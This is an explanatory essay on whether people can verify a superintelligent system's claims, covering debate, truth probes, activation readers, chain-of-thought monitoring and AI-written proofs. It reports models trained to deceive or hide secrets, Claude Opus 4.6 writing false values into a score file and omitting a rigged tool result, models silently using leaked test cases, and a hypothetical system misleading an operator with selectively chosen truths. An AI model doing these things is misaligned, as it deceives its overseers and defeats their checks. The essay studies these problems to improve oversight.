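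A true claim may have no stable argument that people or machines can find, and a long chain of deductions is unstable if the conclusion depends on every link. A superintelligence that reached the right conclusion through such a chain might lose to an estimator that assigned a little doubt to each link. The experiments on judges reveal little about how common unstable arguments are. Carro and colleagues' debaters, for example, had at most 300 words each, too few for a dishonest debater to hide an error very deep in an argument.

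### Misleading with true statements

A debater can also mislead the judge without making any error. Holland and colleagues give the example of a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. A debater who wants people to blame neglected maintenance for the damage can win with true evidence of danger, chosen because it also points to maintenance. The judge correctly concludes that the bridge is unsafe, but also comes to believe that neglected maintenance is to blame, a claim nobody examined.

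Suppose two contractors built the drains in the dam, and each is responsible for half of the defective ones. The operator doesn't know this, and wonders whether the first contractor is responsible for three quarters of the defects or one quarter. The operator asks a system whether the drains need repair. The system, which is trying to discredit the first contractor, correctly answers yes and lists ten defective drains, all built by that contractor. If the operator assumes these examples were picked at random, each one triples the odds of three quarters over one quarter, and all ten together favour three quarters by 59,049 to 1, even though the true share is half.

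Holland and colleagues' remedy is to let the opposing debater also object when the stated probabilities lean in one direction over many rounds. Chance errors tend to cancel out but a deliberate slant doesn't, so checking 100 rounds together reveals a slant about a tenth the size of the smallest detectable in one round. In their theorem, an honest debater still wins a true case at least 60 percent of the time, while a debater with a large enough slant wins less than 1 percent. The judge has to do more work, and slants below the threshold still go undetected.

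The remedy requires a correct probability to compare each number with. When a system chooses which drains to mention, the operator could ask for a random sample instead. But for most arguments in ordinary language, nobody can say how often an unbiased speaker would have mentioned each fact. The opposing system could supply the missing facts, but debate rewards it only for changing the verdict. If both systems agree that the drains need repair, neither gains anything by telling the operator about the second contractor's half.

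## Whether a model's knowledge can be read when its statements cannot be trusted

A judge in a debate learns only what the two systems write. If neither system mentions the second contractor's drains, the operator might still find out about them by examining the systems themselves. As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces long lists of numbers, called *activations*, that later layers use. If the model's answers depend on a fact, its activations must encode that fact in some form, even if the fact never appears in its output.

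Researchers have tried to read such facts with simple classifiers and with models trained to describe another model's activations in words. They also read the text a model writes while working towards an answer.

### Training a probe

A *probe* is a small classifier that takes a model's activations and estimates, for example, whether a statement is true. To train one, researchers give the model a few thousand statements they already know to be true or false. They record the activations at one layer for each statement, then look for a pattern that separates the true from the false.

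The simplest method subtracts the average activations for false statements from the average for true ones. Suppose a layer had only two numbers instead of thousands, and they averaged (4, 2) for true statements and (1, 3) for false ones. The difference is (3, −1), so the probe multiplies the first number by 3 and subtracts the second. The average true statement then scores 10 and the average false one 0, and the dividing line is halfway between them, at 5. A new statement with activations (3, 2) scores 7, so the probe classifies it as true. Logistic regression, another common method, gradually adjusts the weights until the probe gives true statements a probability near 1 and false ones a probability near 0. Neither method changes the model or relies on its answers.

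Because the labels come from people, a probe might learn to track what people would conclude, as a human simulator does.

### Searching for truth without labels

A year before the weak-to-strong experiments, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to do without labels. They relied on the fact that a clear yes-or-no question can't have both answers. Their method, contrast-consistent search, answers each question once with "Yes" and once with "No" and records the activations for both versions. It subtracts the average for all the "Yes" versions from each of them, and does the same for the "No" versions, so that the probe can't simply detect which word came last. It then looks for a probe that keeps this penalty small:

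(p(yes) + p(no) − 1)² + (the smaller of p(yes) and p(no))²

The first part penalises probabilities that don't add up to 1, and the second penalises hedging. If a probe is asked whether 22 + 59 = 237 and gives "yes" a probability of 0.1 and "no" 0.9, its penalty is 0.01. The penalty rises to 0.25 if it gives both answers 0.5, and to 1.45 if it gives both 0.9.

Across five models and ten sets of questions, the method was right 71.2 percent of the time. The models' own answers were right 67.2 percent of the time, and a probe trained with labels reached 83.7 percent. Burns and colleagues tried to mislead the models by starting the prompt with wrongly answered questions. Most models weren't affected, but the accuracy of one model's answers fell from 80.4 to 70.9 percent, while the method's accuracy on that model's activations stayed high, at 83.8 percent.

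*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) showed that the penalty doesn't single out truth. A probe could instead track any property that a question either has or lacks, such as an even number of words. It could give "yes" a probability of 1 and "no" 0 whenever the question has the property, and do the reverse whenever it doesn't. Its penalty would be zero, even though its outputs would not depend on which answer was correct. The property the method finds therefore depends on which is most prominent in the activations.

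To test this, they added the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews. Probes trained without labels often sorted the reviews by the added word and did no better than chance at telling positive reviews from negative ones. When the prompts instead included the opinion of a character named Alice, the probes learned to predict her opinion. Farquhar and colleagues expect later methods of this kind to have the same trouble distinguishing what a model knows from what it infers someone else believes, so at the dam, such a probe might detect the chief engineer's opinion instead of the model's knowledge.

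### Models built to give wrong answers

A better test of a probe uses a model that gives false answers although it could give true ones. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023) describes 96 such models, made by training eight language models on each of 12 sets of questions. Each model learned to answer correctly unless the prompt contained the name Bob, in which case it made one particular kind of mistake. In the addition problems, the mistake was to raise the first digit of the answer by one, so the model would accept 74 as the sum of 23 and 41.

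The researchers trained probes only on prompts without Bob, then tested them on prompts with Bob. They scored each probe by how often it rated a random true statement above a random false one, so guessing would score 0.5. The best kind of probe recovered 89 percent of the gap between the scores for wrong answers and for right ones. In a harder test, they trained the probes on the easiest quarter of the questions and tested them on the hardest quarter, again with Bob in the prompt. A probe that had learned Bob's mistakes scored 0.53, and one trained on correct answers in prompts without him scored 0.87. The best probe scored 0.79, about 75 percent of the way from 0.53 to 0.87. The share of the gap recovered tended to be larger for more capable models, which is encouraging, although the largest model had only 12 billion parameters.

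Probes on middle layers mostly followed the truth, while probes on later layers sometimes followed whatever the model was about to say. Mallen and colleagues suggest using the earliest layer where the probe's accuracy on questions with known answers is close to its best at any layer. This method worked well for Bob, but someone auditing a superintelligence couldn't confirm that it had picked the right layer for the questions she cares about most.

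Contrast-consistent search did worse. It recovered 54 percent of the gap on the hard questions when it learned only from easy questions. When it learned from all the questions, as its inventors intended, it recovered only 15 percent.

The researchers also built an alarm that flagged prompts where the probes' outputs across all the layers looked unusual compared with their outputs on easy prompts without Bob. It did this without working out the right answer. Given one hard prompt with Bob and one without, it rated the one with Bob as more unusual about 95 percent of the time. An alarm like this could alert the dam operator that the system was producing its answer in an abnormal way. But it might also go off when the system gave a true warning about a kind of failure nobody had seen before.

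These models learned the facts before they learned Bob's mistakes, which the researchers usually taught through a small adjustment to the model. When they retrained all of a model's weights instead, the best probe's share of the gap fell from 76 to 69 percent. A system that had learned to mislead people throughout its training might store its knowledge in a form that is harder to read.

### Models that keep a secret

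*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd et al., 2025) trained models to use a piece of information while denying that they had it. One kind gave hints about a secret word without saying it. Another followed a coded instruction, and a third gave advice suited to the user's gender while claiming not to know it. A smaller model, acting as auditor, then tried to guess the secret.

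In the most successful methods, the researchers wrote the first words of the model's reply, such as "My secret is:", and let it continue, or they had it write the user's next message. Neither method looks at activations. With this help, the auditor succeeded more than 90 percent of the time on the coded instruction and the user's gender. Hardly any method worked on the secret word when the auditor asked about it directly, but the results improved when the researchers combined these methods with a request for the word in another language.

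Reading the activations also helped, but less. Cywiński and colleagues explain that a model can refuse a question without using its secret, in which case the activations may contain no trace of the secret. So the dam operator would do better to read the activations while the system forecasts the flow through the foundation than while it refuses to discuss that flow.

In an earlier draft of the same study, reading activations had seemed far more effective for finding the secret word. The researchers had trained those models almost entirely on conversations about the secret, which left unusually clear traces. When they later mixed in at least ten times as many unrelated conversations, the advantage disappeared. Other results on models built for testing could be inflated in the same way. Secrets that a model picks up over long and varied training may be more spread out, and so harder to find.

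### Describing activations in words

A probe can answer only the question it was trained on. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) trained language models to take another model's activations as input and answer many kinds of questions about them in ordinary language. The trained models could handle material unlike their training data, and in test audits they did at least as well as the best existing methods.

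But a describer is itself a language model and may answer from its own knowledge. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) tested describers on questions such as which currency a country uses, and compared them with the same language model given only the text that had produced the activations. With one model, both versions were right 64 percent of the time. With another, the describer was right 61 percent of the time and the text-only version 68 percent.

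Li and colleagues also trained a model to reconstruct the original text from the activations, and found that answers based on the reconstruction were about as good as the describer's on most questions. When the describer had knowledge that the examined model lacked, it tended to make up an answer from that knowledge. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) acknowledges that reconstruction makes such describers hard to evaluate. At the dam, a describer might recover the gauge readings from the system's activations, apply ordinary soil mechanics to them, and give the operator a conclusion that the system never reached.

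*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to train models to describe activations without giving them correct descriptions to learn from. One model turns an activation into a short text, and a second model tries to reconstruct the activation from that text alone. Training rewards both models for an accurate reconstruction, so the text has to contain information about the activation. The reconstructions accounted for 60 to 80 percent of the variation in the original activations.

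The researchers tested the method on Claude Opus 4.6 as it wrote a line to rhyme with "grab it". The description of the model's activation at the end of the first line already mentioned a rabbit. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, edited the other words to match, turned the edited description back into an activation, and added the difference to the model's own activation. The change worked about half the time, and the most common new endings were "mouse" and "house". This shows that the description had captured at least part of what the model was using to plan the line.

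Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a test audit of a model in which researchers had planted a motive. An auditor with these descriptions found the motive in 12 to 15 percent of attempts. Without them, it succeeded in less than 3 percent, even with other tools for examining activations. The descriptions clearly helped, but the auditor still missed the motive in most attempts.

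The descriptions also contain many false details, such as quotations that appear nowhere in the text, and further training didn't make these less common. Broad themes were more reliable than details, and so were claims that recurred in the descriptions of several neighbouring words. However, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could check only claims about the text, so they don't know whether these patterns hold for claims about the model's reasoning.

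### Words that a model is ready to say

In July 2026, Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* described a method that needs no second model. For each word in a model's vocabulary, it finds the pattern of activations that makes the model more likely to say that word later. The method, detailed in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, calculates how a small change in the activations at one layer would affect the model's present and later output, then averages the result over a thousand prompts. The averaging removes effects peculiar to one prompt and leaves the model's general tendency to say a word. This *Jacobian lens* turns a new activation into a ranked list of words.

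When the researchers asked Claude how many legs the animal that spins webs has, "spider" appeared on the list, although it was in neither the question nor the answer. They replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", and the answer changed from 8 to 6. In another test, a single swap of "France" for "China" changed Claude's answers about the country's capital, language, continent and currency. These swaps show that the model was using the patterns. A probe's accuracy alone would not show this, because the probe may be reading information that the rest of the model does not use.

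The lens also showed signs of bad behaviour. In a model that Anthropic's researchers had trained to write subtly sabotaged code, the list included "fake", "secretly" and "fraud" even on ordinary coding requests. An unmodified model's list had no such words. While auditing Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, researchers saw "manipulation" appear as the model wrote false values into a file of scores. Anthropic was studying its own models, but Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind has replicated some of the findings on an open model.

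These patterns make up less than a tenth of the activity inside Claude. The researchers gave it a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the patterns. Claude answered French when asked to name the language, but it still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage. A model can therefore use knowledge that the lens doesn't reach, and a list without suspicious words doesn't prove that the model is honest.

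The basic lens also finds only concepts that match a single entry in the model's vocabulary, usually a word or part of one. The dam system's calculation uses quantities that have no name in soil mechanics. The lens might show "water" or "pressure" in their place, and the engineers would learn little from that.

### Reading the written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. This text, the *chain of thought*, is the easiest evidence to collect because it can be read without special tools. It can be informative because a model can do only a limited amount of reasoning between one word and the next. The model therefore has to write down intermediate results during a long calculation, and it may also have to do so when planning to deceive someone.

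In 2025 Tomek Korbak and colleagues, several of them at OpenAI, argued that this gives developers a valuable but "fragile" way to monitor AI systems, according to Gizmodo. Developers could lose it as a side effect of other decisions. For instance, if they reward reasoning that looks good to a reader, models may learn to write such reasoning regardless of how they actually reach their answers. Fortune (2026) reported that several safety experts also fear a gradual move to designs whose reasoning steps people can't read at all. In September 2026 OpenAI reported that the reasoning of its new model GPT-6 Astra was substantially harder to monitor than that of earlier models.

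Models can also leave out what determined an answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but put a formula in its instructions that rewarded even ones. It nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, although the descriptions of its activations did. When the researchers altered the activations to represent a penalty for even numbers, odd answers became more common, so the reward had influenced an answer that didn't mention it. Yanda Chen and colleagues found in 2025 that models sometimes used information they weren't meant to have, such as leaked test cases for a programming problem, without disclosing it.

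A model can leave out something important even when its answer is correct. In one audit, researchers asked Claude to solve an arithmetic problem with a tool they had secretly rigged to return 492. Claude reported the correct answer, 491, without mentioning that the tool had returned a different number. The descriptions of its activations suggested that it had already worked out 491 before it used the tool, and a separate method of tracing its calculation supported this. A dam operator would want to know if her system had disregarded a gauge reading, even if the system was right.

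If the operator found a plan to mislead her in the system's written reasoning, she would have good reason to distrust its warning. Finding no such plan would be weaker evidence that the warning is honest, especially at this dam, because the written reasoning includes pages her engineers can't follow, and those pages could contain a plan.

### Testing a method on facts that nobody knows

The researchers tested all these methods on things they already knew, such as sums, capital cities and secrets they had planted themselves. Mallen and colleagues explain that researchers have no answers to check against on questions that human experts struggle with. People would most want to read a superintelligence's knowledge on those same questions.

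A probe that acts as a human simulator can also score well on known facts. If engineers' conclusions from the gauges had been right about 980 of 1,000 old dams, a probe that only predicted those conclusions would score 98 percent, and only the other 20 dams could expose it.

A test on unknown facts would need a delayed check, as in Goldman's eclipse example. Researchers would record the probe's answers before anyone learned the truth, then wait for the flood or send in a digging crew. They would also need evidence that the system knew the answer, because a probe that accurately reads a mistaken system will be wrong too. The system might provide that evidence by forecasting the flow in the springs far better than any engineer could without knowing about the channel. Some cases would also have to give the system a reason to say something false. If it always told the truth, a probe that predicted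 its statements would score as well as one that read its knowledge.

A cheaper version uses two teams. One team keeps the records of old excavations secret while the other builds the probe and commits to its answers. This would show whether a probe can go beyond what its makers know, but not whether it can go beyond what anyone knows.

Researchers who have no known answers to check against can also learn something by changing the system's input or its activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues couldn't observe whether a model took a prompt for a test, so they made prompts more or less realistic and confirmed that their readings changed as expected. Engineers could likewise give the dam system gauge data from a dry year and see whether the supposed signal for a channel weakens. They could also remove that signal and see whether the system's forecast for the springs changes. If the forecast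 changed, they would know that the system uses the signal, though "channel" might still be the wrong name for it.

Mallen and colleagues point out that a method can be useful even if it is no more accurate than people's other sources, as long as it makes different mistakes. A probe could give the operator more evidence alongside the gauges and the system's own statement, but only if the system can't control what the probe reads. Anthropic found that Claude has some control over the patterns that Anthropic's lens reads. When researchers told Claude not to think about a subject, the pattern for that subject was weaker than when they told Claude to think about it, but much stronger than when they never mentioned it. Claude is bad at keeping a subject out of its activations on request, but a superintelligence might be much better at it.

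## How much of a superhuman discovery people can come to understand

Even a perfect reading of the dam system's activations might give the engineers only quantities they have no words for. They would then have to learn what those quantities mean, as they once learned the concepts of soil mechanics. People may not always be able to do this.

### In principle and in a lifetime

The physicist David Deutsch believes that people can understand anything that has an explanation. A laptop can carry out any calculation that a supercomputer can, given enough memory and time, and Deutsch thinks people have a similarly general ability to create and grasp explanations. If he is right, a superintelligence could think faster and remember more than people, but people could still come to understand any of its ideas. They could also use paper and computers to make up for some of the difference in speed and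 memory.

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argued in 2019 that advanced AI systems won't be able to explain some of their decisions accurately, and that people won't understand some of the accurate explanations they do get. He reasoned that a fully accurate explanation of a large neural network's decision may have to include billions of numbers, which nobody could follow, and that any explanation short enough to follow leaves most of them out.

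Yampolskiy could be right about real people even if Deutsch is right about people with unlimited time and memory. Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis has 17.4 million lines. Someone who read it for eight hours every day would need about sixteen and a half years at ten seconds a line, or 99 years at a minute a line. Even then, she would only have checked each step, as Lean's kernel does, and she might have no idea why the hypothesis is true. To understand the proof, she would need ideas that let her treat thousands of lines as a single step.

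A good idea can make an argument much shorter. Adding the whole numbers from 1 to 100 one at a time takes 99 steps and gives 5,050. Pairing 1 with 100, 2 with 99 and so on gives 50 pairs that each add up to 101. The pairing is quicker, explains the answer, and works just as well for the numbers from 1 to a million. The length of the first proof found is therefore a poor guide to how much a person must learn to understand the result.

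Some results have no short proof, however. In the usual systems that include ordinary arithmetic, any limit on proof length that a computer can calculate from a statement's length will be too low for some provable statement. Otherwise, a program could find out whether any statement is provable by trying every possible text up to the limit, and logicians showed in the 1930s that no program can do this for every statement. Kurt Gödel also found that adding axioms can make some proofs far shorter, so Deutsch's view may still hold for some of these results, but each enlarged system has its own provable statements whose shortest proofs are enormously long. Nobody knows how many of the truths that people need have only very long proofs.

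### What players have learned from machines

Google DeepMind's chess program AlphaZero learned the game by playing against itself, without studying human games, so it may contain chess knowledge that people lack. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023, published in PNAS in 2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tried to find some of that knowledge and teach it to four grandmasters.

The researchers began with positions where two versions of AlphaZero, 75 rating points apart, preferred different moves. AlphaZero chooses a move by exploring possible lines of play. For each position, the researchers compared the activations along the line it preferred with those along lines it rejected. They then looked for the simplest set of weights that scored the preferred line at least as high as the rejected ones at every step. This resembles training a probe, except that the labels come from AlphaZero's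 choices instead of from people. Each set of weights was a candidate concept.

Schut and colleagues tested whether each concept could be taught by using an earlier version of AlphaZero as a student. They chose a version that agreed with the full program on fewer than a fifth of the positions that exemplified the concept. They trained it on some of those positions, tested it on the rest, and compared its results with those from training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This stage eliminated 97.6 percent of the candidate concepts. They then dropped 27.1 percent of the remainder because patterns from human games could account for them too well. About 1.75 percent of the candidates survived both stages.

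Each grandmaster worked on three or four concepts in three stages, with four puzzles per concept at each stage. They first solved puzzles unaided, then studied AlphaZero's moves and main continuations, and finally solved new puzzles. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
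| 4 | 38% | 44% |

These percentages amount to 13 correct answers out of 52 before and 24 out of 52 after. All four players improved, but the numbers are small and the puzzles varied in difficulty. The study also had no comparison group of grandmasters who studied unrelated positions, so some of the improvement could have come from practice or easier puzzles.

One concept involved gaining space on both sides of the board, even by advancing a pawn near AlphaZero's own king, which players usually avoid. A grandmaster who called part of this plan "not natural" solved none of the concept's four puzzles before the training and two of four afterwards. Another concept, valuing space above an extra pawn, was harder to learn. A grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in one puzzle before the training, but in a later puzzle rejected AlphaZero's move because the opponent could try to hold on to the extra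 material.

The grandmasters learned the concepts from examples, as apprentices often do, rather than from explanations in words, and came a little closer to understanding AlphaZero's play on its own terms. Dam engineers could try the same by studying old dams that the system rates as similar to theirs, along with its forecasts. They would have fewer examples, though, and couldn't play out a failure on a board. The study also kept only concepts that a weaker program could learn, so it shows that people can learn some of AlphaZero's concepts, but it doesn't show how many.

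Professional Go players have had longer to learn from machines. DeepMind's AlphaGo defeated a human world champion in March 2016. In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023), Shin and colleagues used a superhuman program to judge the quality of more than 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. The moves improved significantly after AlphaGo appeared, and more of them were novel. The researchers think innovations spread from machines to people, who then developed new ones themselves.

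A player can memorise the openings a program often plays without understanding them, and a program may rate moves highly when they resemble its own. But if players had only copied programs, they would have had no reason to innovate further. Go players also had unusually good conditions for learning, because programs can evaluate any position they ask about, and they can find out within hours whether an idea works by playing it.

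### Badly explained or too long

For about a year and a half before Alpöge's announcement, interviewers asked mathematicians how they would feel about a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Lean accepted but nobody understood. HeadTopics' *AIによるリーマン予想証明の可能性と人間的理解のジレンマ* reports that Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto said many mathematicians would try to work out a badly explained proof, with help from AI. He said a proof too complicated for anyone to read in a lifetime would make people more confident in something they already believed but would change little about mathematicians' lives.

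An AI proof from October 2026 concerning the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis, was plainly badly explained. Roberts reported in *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’* that it stunned leading mathematicians. OpenAI's paper was 49 pages long, but a few weeks later Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University said he had summarised the argument in half a page, according to Superinteressante's *Por que os matemáticos ainda não conseguem ler a prova de Riemann*. He called OpenAI's papers on the subject horribly written. A summary that short must omit details, and he presumably wrote it for people who know the field, but the main idea was simple enough for them to follow.

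OpenAI's 166-page paper on the Navier-Stokes equations seems to have the same fault. James Maynard said in September that it had been very hard to extract any human understanding from the paper, according to NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)*. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University complained that the paper doesn't explain which parts are important and which are routine. He thought it could help the field after "some serious re-writing". Human mathematicians had also been closing in on the problem, so the ideas are probably not far beyond them.

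It may sometimes be easier to find a new proof than to read the machine's. Superinteressante reports that Youness Lamzouri of the University of Lorraine spent two hours in August on a paper that Claude had written about a problem related to the Riemann hypothesis, then gave up because it was too complicated and "not human". *Simple zeros of the Riemann zeta-function* (2026) cites an August preprint by Alpöge and a co-author, which claims that more than two thirds of the zeta function's zeros are simple and lie on the expected line, and a September preprint in which Lamzouri gives a new proof of that result. If the August preprint was the paper he had given up on, he found his own proof within weeks.

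### The effort to understand the Riemann proof

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis looked like a better candidate for a discovery too long to read. Even Alpöge acknowledged that he was not yet an expert in the parts Claude had worked out, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*. IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026) names one of the areas he hadn't mastered, higher-rank automorphic forms, which are highly symmetric functions. Brian Conrad of Stanford said it was "frankly completely outrageous" to release a proof without fully understanding it, in a New York Times report excerpted in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*

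Alpöge wrote that an ordinary account of the proof would exceed 250,000 pages. Three days later he called the figure a joke and conceded that the Lean code was "full of garbage", Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle* reported. In his original letter, which thezvi quotes, he also predicted that the proof would be massively simplified, probably at once.

That prediction held up well. According to ITHome's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%*, volunteers who mapped the code found that the final argument took up only 6.6 percent of it. The rest built the tools for that argument, including much established mathematics that Lean's library lacked. Deleting unused code saved only about 8 percent, and the shortened version never compiled. Luke Sernau of Anthropic then worked with colleagues and Claude to expand the definitions into one long, flat proof. They simplified it across the original file boundaries, replaced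 some parts with completely different arguments, and put it back into a structured form. Lean let them check that the proof still worked after such changes. Five days after Alpöge's announcement, they released a compact version and a longer one with documentation. But Claude had written all the code and documentation, and no mathematician had yet read the whole proof.

Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo started a guide to the underlying mathematics with help from several AI models. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* reported that he had set out the basic argument in 15 steps. It also reported two much longer accounts, one of 1,687 pages and another of 1,155 pages by Bartosz Naskręcki. AI systems did much of the work on both, and nobody had independently reviewed either in full.

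The most recent account is a six-page note that Olga Holtz of Berkeley posted on 2 December, with help from ChatGPT. MeteoWeb's *L'ipotesi di Riemann spiegata agli esseri umani* (2026) explains its main idea. Holtz defines a weighted sum over certain primes and samples it only at the fourth powers 1, 16, 81, 256 and so on. She proves that if a certain average of these samples stays below a given limit, the Riemann hypothesis is true. A zero of the zeta function away from the expected line would make the sum swing upwards so strongly that the average would exceed the limit. She doesn't prove the hardest part of the argument, that the average stays below the limit.

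| Version | Length | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Alpöge's Lean files | 17.4 million lines | Almost all commentary |
| Sernau's documented version | About 300,000 lines | A proof in ordinary mathematical language |
| Sernau's compact version | About 76,000 lines | The same, and much of the guidance for readers |
| Naskręcki's account | 1,155 pages | A full independent review |
| Rubinstein's guide of 22 November | 265 pages | Proofs of 13 hypotheses behind a central step |
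| Holtz's note | 6 pages | A proof that the average stays below the limit |

A specialist reading five pages a day could finish Naskręcki's account in less than eight months. WIRED's *AIが数学界屈指の難問「リーマン予想」を証明。人間はその解読に苦闘している* reports that Abhishek Saha of Queen Mary University of London expected mathematicians to produce a readable version of under 10,000 pages, and perhaps under 1,000. Even 10,000 pages would take about five and a half years at that pace. By Litt's distinction, then, the proof was unexplained when it appeared, rather than too long to read in a lifetime.

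One person may still find it hard to master everything in the proof. Superinteressante quotes Filippo Nuccio as saying that it seems to contain practically all the number theory of the last 50 years. But mathematicians often divide such work. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London points out in Live Science's *'Proof by intimidation'* that some papers have 20 authors who each understand their own part, and that nobody understands the whole. Engineers could also divide the dam system's reasoning among specialists in soil, water and concrete, but they could then miss a mistake in what one specialist assumes about another's part.

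These proofs can't show how well people would understand a superintelligence's discoveries, because people posed the problems and the AI systems learned from human mathematics and drew heavily on it. A system that developed its own branches of mathematics, or its own science of soils, could be much harder to follow. According to HeadTopics, Terence Tao also notes that the four-colour theorem still has no conceptually clear proof to replace the computer proof. Mathematicians may likewise have to accept some of the AI proofs without a clearer replacement.

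### What a short explanation loses

A reader can get a rough idea of Alpöge's proof from the earlier argument that inspired it. In 1969 Sergei Stepanov found a simpler proof of a statement like the Riemann hypothesis in a related branch of mathematics. His method uses a polynomial whose solutions repeat many times. The number of solutions, counting repeats, can't exceed the polynomial's degree, so if the degree is 100 and each solution repeats at least 10 times, there are at most 10 different ones. Stepanov detected the repeats with calculus, which can't be applied to whole numbers in the same way. Alpöge instead used a chain of *theta lifts*, operations that turn one highly symmetrical function into another, and Claude worked out how long the chain should be.

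This outline conveys a real idea, but someone who knows only the outline couldn't find an error in the proof or tell whether the method would work on another problem. It also leaves out what people learn from failed attempts. According to Superinteressante, Tao calls this surrounding knowledge a "penumbra" of insight and says machine proofs can lack it even when they are correct. A mathematician who has spent months on a problem usually knows which assumptions are essential and why more obvious methods don't work.

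People can also overestimate what a fluent explanation has taught them. Tao told Live Science that people could once recognise bad mathematicians because they wrote badly and emphasised the wrong things, but that "AI has broken that signal". According to Superinteressante, Bryce Kerr of the University of New South Wales asks an AI model for an overview of an AI-written paper and its new ideas, then tries to fill in the details himself. If he can, he has some evidence that the explanation was right and that he understood it.

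Missing detail matters to a decision only if it would change what someone should do. People may need very little of a proof to use its result. *On the Fujii conjectures* (Neroli, 2026), for example, uses a version of the Riemann hypothesis to disprove one conjecture about primes from 1988 and prove another. That work depends on the hypothesis being true, but not on an explanation of why it is.

Suppose the dam system calculates a different safe rate for lowering the reservoir in each kind of weather, but its summary gives the operator a single rate of 30 centimetres a day. If the safe limit varies between 35 and 60 centimetres, the summary is safe to follow even though it leaves out a great deal. At worst, the operator takes 20 days to lower the water by 6 metres when she could have taken 10. But if the limit falls to 20 centimetres after a wet month, following the summary could make the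 dam's upstream face slump.

The operator could ask for the lowest safe limit in any weather without understanding how the system calculates it, though she would have to trust the answer. She would have more trouble if a landslide blocked one of the gates halfway through. An engineer who understood why 30 centimetres was safe might be able to work out a new rate, but the operator would have to ask again. Similarly, someone who has memorised that the numbers from 1 to 100 add up to 5,050 can't use that to add the numbers from 1 to 200 unless they also understand the pairing.

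### Keeping people who can ask questions

The grandmasters could learn from AlphaZero's examples because they had already spent most of their lives on chess. Park argues that societies need to keep training experts of that kind, especially in mathematics, even if machines can produce the results. He calls a proof "a product" and understanding "a capacity", which people acquire through years of practice and can't quickly recover once lost.

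His best example is a small neural network that researchers had trained on modular arithmetic, the arithmetic of a clock, where 9 plus 5 is 2. They found that the network turned addition into rotation around a circle, using mathematics from Fourier analysis that nobody had taught it. They could recognise the method only because they already knew Fourier analysis. Similarly, if no engineer knew how water moves through soil, nobody could understand even a dam system that used ordinary soil mechanics.

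Checking also requires expertise. Park describes an attempt to have an automated system formalise the disproof of Erdős's conjecture in Lean. Lean's library lacked the number theory that the argument needed, so the system filled the gap with placeholder structures that passed Lean's checks but proved nothing. Spotting the problem required knowing what those structures should have meant.

American universities are training fewer mathematicians. Park reports that George Washington University admitted no new funded doctoral students in mathematics in 2026, and that Harvard cut its doctoral intake by more than half. He wants the government to provide more secure funding for mathematical training and research, and to create public institutions where experts can test advanced AI systems without depending on the companies that build them.

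Park's evidence shows that the supply of experts is under pressure, but not how many a country needs or whether they could keep up with a superintelligence. He admits that no community of mathematicians would make humanity equal to one. AI tutors might also let people learn faster, as the Go records suggest. Park replies that nobody would attempt open-heart surgery after only watching videos of it, because expertise is practised judgment. The Go records don't show whether tutoring can replace practice, since the professionals had already trained for years and still had matches to play. If the dam system made every decision about gates and drilling, young engineers would have much less chance to practise, however good their tutor was.

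## Which decisions can safely rest on partial understanding

The dam operator can't wait for engineers to learn the system's concepts, so she has to decide with what she understands now. Whether that is enough depends on what she would lose by acting on a false claim and what she would lose by ignoring a true one.

### How likely a claim has to be

Suppose lowering the reservoir costs $2 million in lost irrigation water and, if the warning is right, prevents a $1 billion failure. The failure would cost 500 times as much as the water, so lowering the reservoir saves money on average if the warning has more than a 1 in 500 chance of being right. She should act if she thinks the chance is higher than that.

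She should therefore act on many warnings that are probably false. In an earlier example, a system assessed 10,000 dams and gave about 30 false warnings and at most one true one. If the system catches the dam that will fail, each warning has about a 3 percent chance of being right, and lowering all 31 reservoirs would cost 62 million and prevent a loss of 1 billion.

Suppose the same system recommends injecting a new sealing compound into every large dam in the country. If the plan is sound, it saves 1 billion in repairs. If it isn't, the compound slowly destroys the dams, at a cost of 1,000 billion. Where p is the probability that the plan is sound, it is worth carrying out only if p × 1 billion is more than (1 − p) × 1,000 billion, so p must be above 1,000/1,001, or just over 99.9 percent.

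If the operator were 95 percent sure of each claim, she should lower the reservoir but reject the plan, because the plan would lose about 49 billion on average. In both cases, the threshold her confidence must exceed to justify acting is the loss from acting on a false claim, divided by the sum of that loss and the net gain from acting on a true one.

A threshold of 99.9 percent is very hard to reach. The operator would need to audit about 3,000 claims of the same kind, and find them all correct, to be 95 percent confident that the system's error rate is below 0.1 percent. For the reservoir, a system whose warnings were usually wrong would be good enough.

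### Small steps and selected warnings

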